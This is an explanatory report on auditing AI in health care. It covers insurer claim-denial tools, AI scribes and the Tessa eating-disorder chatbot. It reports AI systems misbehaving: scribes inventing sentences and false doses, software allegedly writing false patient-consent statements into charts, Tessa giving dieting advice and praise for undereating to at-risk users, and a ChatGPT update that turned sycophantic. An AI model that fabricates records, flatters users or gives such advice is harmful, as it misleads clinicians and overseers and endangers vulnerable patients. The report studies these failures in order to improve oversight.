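Cigna also says that PxDx uses no artificial intelligence or machine learning. This seems right, because people wrote the list and the software matches codes against it without learning from data. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". This is harder to accept, because a fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

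The case is still relevant to AI because a doctor would also have had to review the claims if a learned model had flagged them, and the review would probably have been harder. A doctor who knows the list can predict where it will fail, such as on a first test for an undiagnosed deficiency. A learned model's errors are less predictable, so a reviewer has to read more of the record to find them.

Patients suing Cigna in federal court in California had insurance plans under which a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the court held that under the plans' plain language, an algorithm may not make that decision even if a medical director "pushes the button". The judge assumed that the patients' allegations were true, as courts do when deciding a motion to dismiss, so he has not ruled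 on what Cigna's doctors did.

The judge also dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that covered their tests. Three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx because Cigna sends a separate letter with each PxDx denial, and its records contained no such letters for them. A basic record of which system handled a claim can thus affect whether a patient can sue over that system.

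Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to ask to represent a wider class. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

Another lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses for members of Medicare Advantage plans. Through these plans, private insurers provide Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing facility, nH Predict uses the experience of past patients to estimate how long she will stay and what help she will need afterwards.

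Patients and their families sued in November 2023. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, had fractured a leg and an ankle, and the insurer stopped paying for his care after about 19 days. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the predictions determined coverage decisions and that the company disciplined or fired employees who did not follow them. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a report by the health news outlet STAT that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of their projected length. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, which would leave almost no room for clinical judgement if the goal applied to each patient, and somewhat more if it applied to an average.

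UnitedHealth denies this. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it says that only physicians deny coverage, that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient, and that they do not rely on nH Predict. Its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it, and they refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors. The coordinators use nH Predict's predictions to plan discharges and to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility.

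Even if the company's account is accurate, the tool could affect who loses coverage. An earlier review date lets a coordinator refer the case sooner to a doctor who may end coverage. That doctor could decide conscientiously without seeing the prediction. To detect this influence, an auditor would have to compare the dates coverage ended with the dates the tool predicted.

The plaintiffs also cite a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase fits their allegations but does not establish that the tool caused it. UnitedHealth handed management of this care to naviHealth in July 2019, when it also started using nH Predict, so the organisation reviewing the claims changed along with the software.

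In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, requires the company to produce documents on the tool's design and use, and on how the company's AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It also requires records on how UnitedHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. Those staff records may matter most, because they could show whether employees were free to disagree with a prediction.

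No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made the decisions. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth still denied the allegations. The court had not certified a class by then. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may be delayed, because on 1 September the court told the parties to propose extensions (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

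### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

When California's Senate Bill 1120 took effect on 1 January 2025, state law already allowed only a licensed physician, or another professional competent to judge the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. The patients suing Cigna rely on that rule. The bill extends it to automated systems by barring AI systems, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

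Whether PxDx is an "algorithm" makes no difference under SB 1120, because code-matching software is clearly a software tool. An insurer would struggle to explain how a doctor had considered a patient's history without opening the file. But the law sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases one doctor may decide. It would probably not help the patients in the nH Predict case, since federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans.

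Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs itself, began the WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and the government has promised that licensed clinicians will make any decision to refuse payment. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to deny more requests and keep reviews short. Cigna also promised in its plans that a medical director would decide, so the government will need evidence of what the clinicians in the pilot do.

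### What time, overrides and appeals can show

The time spent on each decision is most useful for showing that a review did not happen, since nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. A longer time does not show that the review was good, because doctors who edited AI-drafted replies still left planted errors in them.

A short review can also be appropriate, since a doctor may need only a few seconds to reject a claim that arrives without a diagnosis code. Suppose a reviewer spends two seconds on each of 90 easy claims and five minutes on each of ten hard ones, for an average of about 32 seconds. A colleague who spends 32 seconds on every claim has the same average but is probably reading too little of the hard ones. An auditor should therefore check whether harder cases take longer and whether the reviewer opened the record at all.

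If Cigna's figure is accurate, easy cases cannot fully explain it. In 100 hours, doctors could spend two minutes each on only 3,000 of the 300,000 claims, or 1%, even if the rest took no time. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, which probably discouraged them from slowing down. If a regulator set a minimum review time, doctors might simply leave cases open on their screens until it passed.

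The override rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects the system's output. A rate near zero over thousands of cases suggests that nobody is checking, unless the system is almost always right. A higher rate doesn't prove that the reviews are careful. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer who overrides 2% of cases at random has the same override rate as a perfect reviewer. Pressure from managers can also distort the rate. If UnitedHealth did punish staff for departing from predictions, a low override rate would be partly due to fear of discipline.

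Of these figures, the share of denials reversed on appeal is the easiest to misread, because most denials are never appealed. In 2023 the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna that members of its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to ProPublica. These were not PxDx claims. At those rates, patients would appeal 20 of every 100 denials and win 16, and nobody would know whether the other 80 were correct. If every appeal were decided correctly, anywhere from 16% to 96% of the denials could be wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true figure may be well below 80%.

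InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* quotes the plaintiffs' claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". This figure has the same problem, because it seems to come from appeals. The plaintiffs also say that over 80% of appealed denials were reversed, but UnitedHealth answers that the data appear to cover the whole Medicare Advantage market.

Appeals are even less informative for PxDx. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, and many patients will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than fight it. If a doctor's office resubmits a claim with a new code and Cigna pays, the original denial may never appear in the appeal figures. An appeal can also succeed because the patient sends new evidence, even if the first reviewer was careful. A failed appeal doesn't mean the denial was right, as van Terheyden's first appeal shows.

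An insurer could learn more by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. The doctors would decide each case from the full record, without knowing the original decision. At ten minutes a case, 300 cases would take 50 hours, half the time Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on all 300,000 cases.

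## AI note-taking and the records needed to check it

A doctor who re-examines an insurer's denial relies on the patient's record, and software now drafts many of those records. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. Her review is meant to keep errors out of the record, but she may have only her memory of what the patient said to check the note against. When a doctor checks an AI-drafted message, she can compare it with what the patient wrote.

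### From speech to note

An AI scribe records the conversation, transcribes it, and turns the transcript into a note. Some products also pull information from the patient's existing record, assign clinical codes or draft referral letters, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*.

The transcript can contain words that nobody said. Speech-recognition systems often convert sound directly into letters, with no dictionary or other linguistic check. This makes invented text more likely, according to Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper*, and poor audio probably adds to the risk.

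The note can be wrong even if the transcript is perfect. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider health care, distinguishes transcription, which only has to be faithful to what people said, from writing a note, which takes judgement about what is relevant and what is safe to omit. The language model may leave out an allergy, or record an option the doctor mentioned as a prescription. The clinician can also add a mistake while editing.

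### Nabla and the deleted audio

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a scribe made by Nabla. The company had built it on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and adapted it to medical language. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" where errors could have serious consequences.

Nabla's AI tool transcribed an estimated 7 million medical visits. It erased the original audio, for what the company's chief technology officer called "data safety reasons", so nobody could compare the notes with what the doctor and patient had said. In *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, said that errors can't be caught if the ground truth is taken away.

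There was good reason to want the audio, because Whisper can add sentences that nobody spoke. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran thousands of short clips from a research archive through it and found such inventions, often around pauses or background noise. One was a medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics". The researchers judged nearly 40% of the inventions harmful or concerning. Press reports of the total differ. Burke and Schellmann give 187 inventions in more than 13,000 clips, while *Doctors Are Using AI to Transcribe Conversations With Patients* (Shibu, 2024) gives 312 affected clips out of 13,140, so the rate is roughly 1.4% or 2.4% of clips. The share of consultations with at least one invention could be higher, because a consultation is much longer than a clip.

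Those outdated figures describe an early version of Whisper on general speech, without Nabla's medical training, so they can't be used as an error rate for Nabla's notes.

Nabla replied in a blog post that transcripts did not go straight into the patient's record. A language model first checked each fact against the transcript and the patient's context, and Nabla accepted only facts with "definitive proof", according to TechYes' *Open ai whisper hospitals transcription hallucinations studies* (2024). The company added that nobody had reported invented text as a significant issue in 9 million consultations.

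The check probably helps catch errors that the model makes when writing the note. It is much weaker against errors in the transcript, because it would treat a sentence that Whisper invented as evidence that the note is correct. The patient's context might reveal that a drug doesn't exist, but not that a plausible dose is wrong. The lack of complaints is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a clinician who suspects an error but only half-remembers the conversation has no recording to check. These accounts date from 2024, and Nabla may have changed its speech model or its policy on audio since then.

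### Errors in newer scribes

Newer studies test the finished notes. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care in 2025. None was consistently free of errors, and all of them left out information.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed audit in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations, none involving a real patient's care, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and two models then tried to refute each candidate error. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one candidate error withstood this check. The figure was 24.8% when invented names, sexes and dates were excluded, because a scribe connected to the patient's record might have got these right.

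Some of the errors could harm patients. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from a patient having a heart attack.

The reported error rate depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers count. When Fox and colleagues told the same model to be lenient, it accepted 79.0% of a sample of candidate errors, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates therefore needs to know how each vendor counted errors.

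Two doctors checked separate samples of the findings. One, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21, and the other, an independent clinician, upheld all 12. However, they also upheld all 13 candidate findings that the models had rejected and the researchers had mixed in. Either the models were too strict or the doctors tended to agree with whatever the researchers showed them.

Doctors who rated notes from their own consultations reported problems in about a third of them, close to the audit's 31.3%. In the summer of 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of the rated notes and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, the doctors found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected,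 such as a wrong dose in the treatment plan. They rated the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so the count excludes anything they had forgotten.

Across the 960 notes with editing data, the doctors typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes untouched. This light editing may have been appropriate, because 68% of the rated notes had no reported problem. But some doctors changed about 2% of the words on average and others more than two thirds, even though they used the same tool, so either their standards or their attention must have differed a lot.

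Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) explains that to find one, a clinician has to notice that something is missing and reconstruct it from memory. Automated evaluators, which are language models that score another model's output, may also miss omissions. In experiments reported in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), they could verify what a note contained but did little better than chance at spotting what it left out.

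### Tracing a wrong dose

Suppose a doctor means to prescribe 15 mg of prednisolone, a steroid, but the signed note gives 50 mg. A pharmacist questions the dose two weeks later. The table shows four ways this could have happened and the dose each record would contain.

| What went wrong | Recording | Transcript | AI draft | Signed note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor misspoke | 50 mg | 50 mg | 50 mg | 50 mg |
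| The speech software misheard | 15 mg | 50 mg | 50 mg | 50 mg |
| The language model changed the dose | 15 mg | 15 mg | 50 mg | 50 mg |
| The doctor mistyped while editing | 15 mg | 15 mg | 15 mg | 50 mg |

A reviewer with all four records only has to find the first one with the wrong dose. Without the recording, she can't tell a slip of the tongue from a mishearing, because every remaining record has 50 mg. Nabla's check against the transcript would have passed the note in both cases. If the hospital keeps only the signed note, she can't tell which of the four explanations is correct.

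A clinician's slip of the tongue probably affected one patient, but software that transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" may have done so in dozens of consultations, and the hospital would need to check for other cases. Fox and colleagues found a software error of this kind in a note that halved the paracetamol dose a clinician had prescribed. They could identify it because their recordings came with transcripts that the AI scribe had not produced. Hospitals usually have no such transcripts, so they need the audio.

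For quality review, an interaction log should contain:

- the recording, and anything the clinician typed in;
- the transcript and the draft note as the software first produced them;
- the versions of the speech model, the language model and the prompt or note template;
- any documents the system retrieved, such as an old medication list;
- the clinician's edits and the text she signed;
- the times when the consultation ended, when she opened the draft and when she signed it.

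The retrieved documents could reveal a fifth explanation for the dose. The scribe may have copied 50 mg from an old prescription that the patient once took for an asthma attack. Version numbers would show whether a run of wrong doses began with a software update. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three products they tested, so they could report only when each note was made.

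A hospital also has to store the original transcript, even if it keeps the audio. Koenecke found that running Whisper again on the same file produced different fabrications, according to Futurism, so the hospital cannot count on recreating the text the doctor saw. Timestamps are mainly useful for finding notes that a doctor signed too quickly to have read.

Hospitals take a risk if they assume that the vendor has all these records. At Davis, the vendor could supply editing data for only 960 of the 7,545 individual notes, or about one in eight, because of technical problems. Even where the law sets a minimum period for keeping logs, as the EU AI Act does, a hospital may still have to negotiate what they contain.

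### The privacy case for deletion

Nabla had a serious reason to delete audio. Under the principle of data minimisation in European and British privacy law, organisations should keep only the personal data that a stated purpose requires. A recording contains much more than a note, including the patient's voice, remarks about relatives and things the patient regrets saying. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that patients may be less willing to discuss subjects such as substance abuse if a scribe is recording. If a patient held back important information, even a complete log of the conversation would be of limited use.

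Access controls reduce this risk. A hospital can encrypt recordings, restrict them to trained reviewers and log who listens. It can also bar managers from using the recordings to judge staff, which would make doctors less likely to switch the scribe off. These measures help little if the company that holds the data can later use it for something else.

In 2026, OpenAI changed its policy on using health conversations in ChatGPT, which is not a scribe but can connect to a user's medical records. When it introduced the feature to US users in July, it promised not to train its foundation models on conversations that used those records, whatever setting the user chose (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, now allows it to use these conversations, and content derived from them, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.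 *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) reports that the setting is on by default for personal accounts.

OpenAI still does not train its foundation models on the synced records themselves. This protects patients less than it seems to, because the answer to a question about a blood test will often repeat the result. Users can switch the setting off, but someone who connected her records in July because of the original promise would first have to learn that it had changed.

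A lawsuit alleges that the AI scribe company Abridge used recordings from Dayton Children's Hospital to improve its products without proper consent from parents (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

There is a decent argument for letting vendors learn from logs, since a vendor that finds out why its software transcribed a dose incorrectly can fix the problem for every hospital. But a small set of error reports with names removed would often be enough. Patients would have less reason to object to the log if the contract let the vendor use it for quality review but not for general training.

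### The consent statement at Sharp HealthCare

Logs can also contain false information about oversight. In November 2025 a patient, Jose Saucedo, sued Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego, alleging that one of its clinics had used Abridge's scribe to record his July appointment without telling him. He learned of the recording when he read his medical notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*.

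California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. The complaint alleges that Abridge automatically wrote in charts that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when this had not happened. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) reports the suit's estimate that more than 100,000 patients may have been recorded. Sharp declined to comment on pending litigation. In April 2026, patients brought a similar suit over Abridge against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other Californian organisations, according to TechTarget.

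If software inserted consent statements into Sharp's charts by default, as alleged, an auditor who checked the charts for consent would have found almost perfect compliance. Such a statement shows how someone set up the template, but not whether the patient was asked or agreed. The record would be better if the clinician had to enter the patient's answer herself, with the time, before the AI scribe could start.

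The recording might settle whether anyone asked Saucedo, but the clinic allegedly told him that the recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month before being deleted. A patient who finds a false statement in her notes six weeks after an appointment could have no way to disprove it. Deleting recordings quickly protects patients' privacy, but here it could also destroy the best evidence of a privacy violation.

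### England's rules on keeping recordings

NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, has tried to balance these interests. It issued its first guidance on scribes in April 2025, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), and has since revised it. The guidance tells organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, make users approve every output before anyone acts on it, and audit the notes regularly. Organisations should also collect and analyse their own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer.

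It suggests asking suppliers how long they keep each type of data for review and audit, including the audio, the transcript, the user's interactions and the final output. This is close to the list above but does not mention model or prompt versions. Because it is only a question, a supplier could answer that it keeps nothing.

Under NHS England's privacy guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, clinicians don't need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care, but they must tell the patient about it at the start and stop if the patient objects. They must check every note "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review". Once a clinician has signed the note as accurate, the organisation can delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy.

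Without that exception, the evidence that could show whether a clinician had checked a note properly would be deleted once she signed it. Preston and colleagues argue that holding clinicians responsible does not make their review effective, and that neither training nor accountability seems to solve automation bias. If they are right, the exception matters more than the duty to check. An audit of signed notes alone can find contradictions and missing sections, but not a plausible dose that nobody prescribed.

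Hospitals could easily give up the exception by accident, because the guidance includes a script in which clinicians tell patients that the recording will be deleted after the clinician has checked the notes. A hospital that wants to keep some recordings for audit would have to change that script first.

Patients in England can request a copy of a recording while it exists, and the organisation must then pause its deletion. In Washington state, however, a trial court ruled in August 2026 that a clinic's recording served an "administrative purpose" and that the patient had no right to it under the state's medical records law, as Henry reports in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

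The AMA supported the clinic and compared such recordings to dictation and handwritten notes. That comparison seems weak because dictation preserves only the doctor's account, while a recording also preserves what the patient said. The ruling doesn't stop a clinic from using recordings for its own quality review, but a patient who suspects an error would have to trust the clinic to check the recording.

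A reasonable compromise would be to keep every recording for a short time and a small random sample for longer. A hospital with 10,000 scribed consultations a month could keep 200 recordings (2%) for longer and tell patients in advance. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours. If errors were as common as in the audit by Fox and colleagues, reviewers would find about 60 faulty notes, enough to notice a large increase after a software update.

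Keeping all recordings for 60 days, for example, would also have preserved the one needed to check the wrong dose that the pharmacist queried after two weeks. But the recording would be gone if a doctor discovered a year later that the scribe had left out a patient's first mention of a lump.

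## The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa and the limits of user reports

Stored records help only if someone has a reason to look at them, often a complaint. Makers of health AI commonly promise that users can report a bad answer. The chatbot Tessa is a useful test of that promise. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, withdrew Tessa because it had given dieting advice, including to people who mentioned their eating disorders.

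### A script that experts wrote and kept correcting

Tessa began as a cheaper version of an online prevention course. The course worked better with human moderators, but they spent over 45 minutes with participants, according to MDedge. With funding from NEDA, researchers at several universities adapted the course for a chatbot platform run by X2AI, later renamed Cass. The bot led users through eight conversations, using replies prewritten by the researchers.

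*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Half got the chatbot and half went on a waiting list. After six months, concern about weight and shape had fallen slightly more in the chatbot group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high in the chatbot group (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). The bot made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had absorbed the ideal of thinness. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist on NEDA's research council, told MDedge that a comparison with a waiting list can't show whether the bot works better than other kinds of help.

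The researchers also reviewed the bot's transcripts monthly for six months, covering about 157,000 messages in at most 60 hours (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*). One user, asked when she had felt best about her body, wrote that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones, and the bot praised her. Another gave "Don't eat" as her healthy eating goal, and the bot invited her to pat herself on the back. The researchers replaced the praise with neutral wording, but the new reply still didn't address the plan to stop eating.

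Specialists wrote the script, but it still produced harmful exchanges, which they found by reading transcripts. Chan and colleagues advised continuing the reviews after a program was finished, because any change could introduce new faults. When they added a reminder message, for example, the unsubscribe function stopped working.

### The upgrade, the post and the withdrawal

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year Cass added what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to write new answers. Rauws says NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says Cass never told the charity about the change and that the charity would have refused it, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). She told TheWrap, in *Eating Disorder Chatbot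 Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". The contract might show whether Cass was allowed to make the change, but not whether anyone at NEDA knew about it.

In March 2023 NEDA announced that it would close its telephone and online helpline, days after the staff had unionised. News coverage of the closure led Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, to try Tessa in late May. The chatbot suggested that she lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. It also recommended skinfold calipers, which measure body fat. When she replied that she had used them during her eating disorder, it suggested places to buy them, according to The New York Times' *A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its 'Harmful' Focus on Weight Loss* (2023).

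Maxwell published the advice on Instagram. A NEDA vice-president commented, "this is a flat out lie", then asked for screenshots. By Maxwell's account, the vice-president also deleted the comment (The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023)). Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar advice from Tessa after typing that she had an eating disorder and that her therapist had advised her against losing weight. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

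### Who was reading the transcripts?

In an email to helpline volunteers, NEDA described Tessa as "a moderated, fully automated resource". Chan and colleagues had used "moderated" to describe the bot's own job of encouraging users, which human moderators used to do, and their introduction warned users that nobody was moderating the chat in real time. But a volunteer could easily take the word to mean that people were watching.

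After the launch, responsibility was unclear. According to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had led the research, was not involved in Tessa's development at the time. NEDA thought it was still offering the original closed system, and Cass ran the software. None of them told reporters that anyone had kept up the monthly reading.

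Cass evidently had the logs, because after Maxwell's post it determined that about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged over that holiday weekend contained unhealthy advice. At the researchers' earlier pace of about 1.4 seconds a message, reading all 25,000 would have taken about ten hours. That pace is only feasible for short, mostly scripted texts, so generated answers would take longer. But a sample would have been enough to find the problem. If one message in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The rate may have been lower in ordinary weeks, because many people that weekend were deliberately asking about weight loss.

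Both NEDA and Cass cited the 0.1% figure to defend Tessa. It makes the problem look smaller than it was, because one conversation contains many messages. Users in the researchers' review exchanged about 65 messages each with the bot. At that rate, 25,000 messages would come from about 380 people, and if each bad message went to a different person, about one user in 15 would have received one. The true share was probably lower, since testers tend to have shorter chats and some got several bad messages. Neither organisation gave the share of people affected, which matters more than the share of messages.

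### A new version needs a new review

*All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on AI in eating-disorder care, cites a chatbot suspended in 2023 as a sign that flaws can occur even after validation in randomised trials. If the chatbot is Tessa, the example is a little unfair to the trial, which tested a version that could not compose its own answers. Experts had approved that version, but NEDA could infer very little from their approval about the version that recommended a calorie deficit to Conason.

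A change of software should trigger a new review. This rule has to bind the vendor, because NEDA could not review a change it did not know about. For example, a contract could require the vendor to give notice and let the customer keep the old version until the review is done. NEDA was getting Tessa for free, so it may have had little power to insist on such terms.

It is also hard to say which changes should require review. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, reported that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones such as chips. Rauws says this text was scripted and had nothing to do with generative AI, and Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it. If both are right, somebody added to the script without the original experts, and a rule for major upgrades alone would not have covered that change. A safer rule would cover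 anything that can alter what users read, with a quick check for small edits and a full review for a new model.

An expert can read a whole script, but not every answer that a generative model might give. She can instead keep a fixed set of risky questions and ask them again after each change. *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025), which uses expert input to describe how generative AI can endanger people with eating disorders, could supply some of these questions. Asking 50 questions five times each would produce 250 answers, which would take about four hours to read at a minute per answer. Conason's whole conversation lasted about 15 minutes, so a reviewer who had tried Conason's questions in 2022 would have had a good chance of finding the problem.

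The change of audience also matters. The trial enrolled women at risk of an eating disorder and excluded anyone who screened positive for one. Before the launch, Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that NEDA would also offer the bot to people who screened positive, but The Wall Street Journal reports that NEDA meant it only for those at risk. In practice, Conason could keep chatting after saying that she had an eating disorder.

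Some developers have kept to scripts. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) and *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) both tested rule-based chatbots. Approval is far more meaningful for this kind of chatbot, but the chatbot copes badly with unexpected replies.

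### What happened to the earlier reports

Maxwell's public post led to Tessa's withdrawal, but Ostroff had already reported a problem. A working feedback channel takes a report through five stages, and Ostroff's report completed only some of them.

| Stage | What should happen | What happened to Ostroff's report |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The operator receives the bad answer, with the conversation and software version | NEDA passed on her screenshots |
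| Triage | A qualified person judges the danger and how fast to act | Not publicly known |
| Investigation | Someone finds the cause and searches the logs for similar answers | In June 2023 Cass and the researchers still disagreed about where the text came from |
| Fix | The operator removes the cause and tests the change | The text quickly disappeared |
| Answer | The reporter learns what the operator found | In 2023 Ostroff was still guessing how the text got there |

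Rauws said that another report, in early 2023, was about an answer from the generative feature, and that Cass dealt with it "right away" after NEDA passed it on. Thompson said she did not know which case he meant. If Rauws is right, NEDA had evidence months before Maxwell's post that Tessa was producing unscripted answers. A shared, numbered list of reports would have shown whether NEDA had that evidence.

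In *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), also from The Wall Street Journal, Rauws says Cass needed less than an hour to fix flaws that users pointed out. That speed is impressive for correcting a typing error in a script. For a generative feature, an hour is long enough to block one bad answer but probably too short to learn what else the feature might produce. Cass seems to have treated each report as a separate fault, but after the second it should have considered switching the feature off.

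The "flat out lie" comment shows how triage can fail. NEDA believed that Tessa could only give scripted answers, so a true report looked false. Whoever receives reports should check the log before deciding whether to believe the user.

### Why few bad answers lead to a report

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe, because the operator hears about a bad answer only if the user recognises it as bad and reports it. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a health chatbot gives seriously wrong advice in 100 of 10,000 conversations. If a fifth of those users notice and one in 20 of those who notice reports it, the operator receives one report. If an update doubles the number of errors, the operator receives two, too small an increase to recognise as a trend.

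Calculating the share of bad answers that users reported requires a count of both the reports and the bad answers. Thompson told The Wall Street Journal that 5,200 people had used Tessa before the holiday weekend without complaining to NEDA, which is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's report. Neither NEDA nor Cass published a count of bad answers from those 15 months, so even a correct count of complaints could not give a reporting rate. Maxwell made the same point at the time, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

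AI scribes offer a rough comparison. When researchers asked the doctors at Davis to rate their notes, the doctors found invented information in more than a tenth of them. Nabla had heard of no significant problem with invented information in millions of consultations. The products differ, and so do the standards for what counts as a problem, but the gap is so large that much of it probably exists because the Davis doctors were asked about their notes.

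Patients often can't recognise a medical error, so it is harder for them than for doctors to report one. Tessa gave ordinary dieting advice, which doctors consider generally safe for people who need to lose weight. Someone with anorexia might have welcomed it, so the users in most danger were probably the least likely to object. The people known to have complained were an eating-disorder consultant, a psychologist and the head of a charity, all of whom were testing the bot.

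In the transcripts that Chan and colleagues quote, users swore at Tessa when it repeated itself or would not let them unsubscribe. None of the users it praised for undereating objects in the excerpts, but those excerpts end with Tessa's reply, so they don't show how the users responded. An operator that ranked problems by the number of complaints would therefore fix the unsubscribe function before the praise for undereating.

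Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect far more responses than a complaint form, but they measure whether the user liked the answer. A person who asks how many calories to cut will probably prefer a number to a refusal. If the developer trains the model on those ratings, the model will learn to give the number. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model too agreeable, and said a new training signal based on such ratings had probably contributed.

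Reports can also go to the wrong organization. According to The New York Times, a different charity, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, took helpline calls from people upset by Tessa. NEDA might also have heard from them through its own helpline, but it was closing that helpline.

A better reporting system would have a "this could be harmful" button beside each answer, separate from the rating, and automatically attach the conversation and the chatbot's version to each report. It would also ask some users a few days later whether they had acted on the advice and what happened. Neither measure would help much with errors that patients can't recognize, so someone qualified still has to read a sample of the conversations that nobody complained about.

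### Regulators and courts

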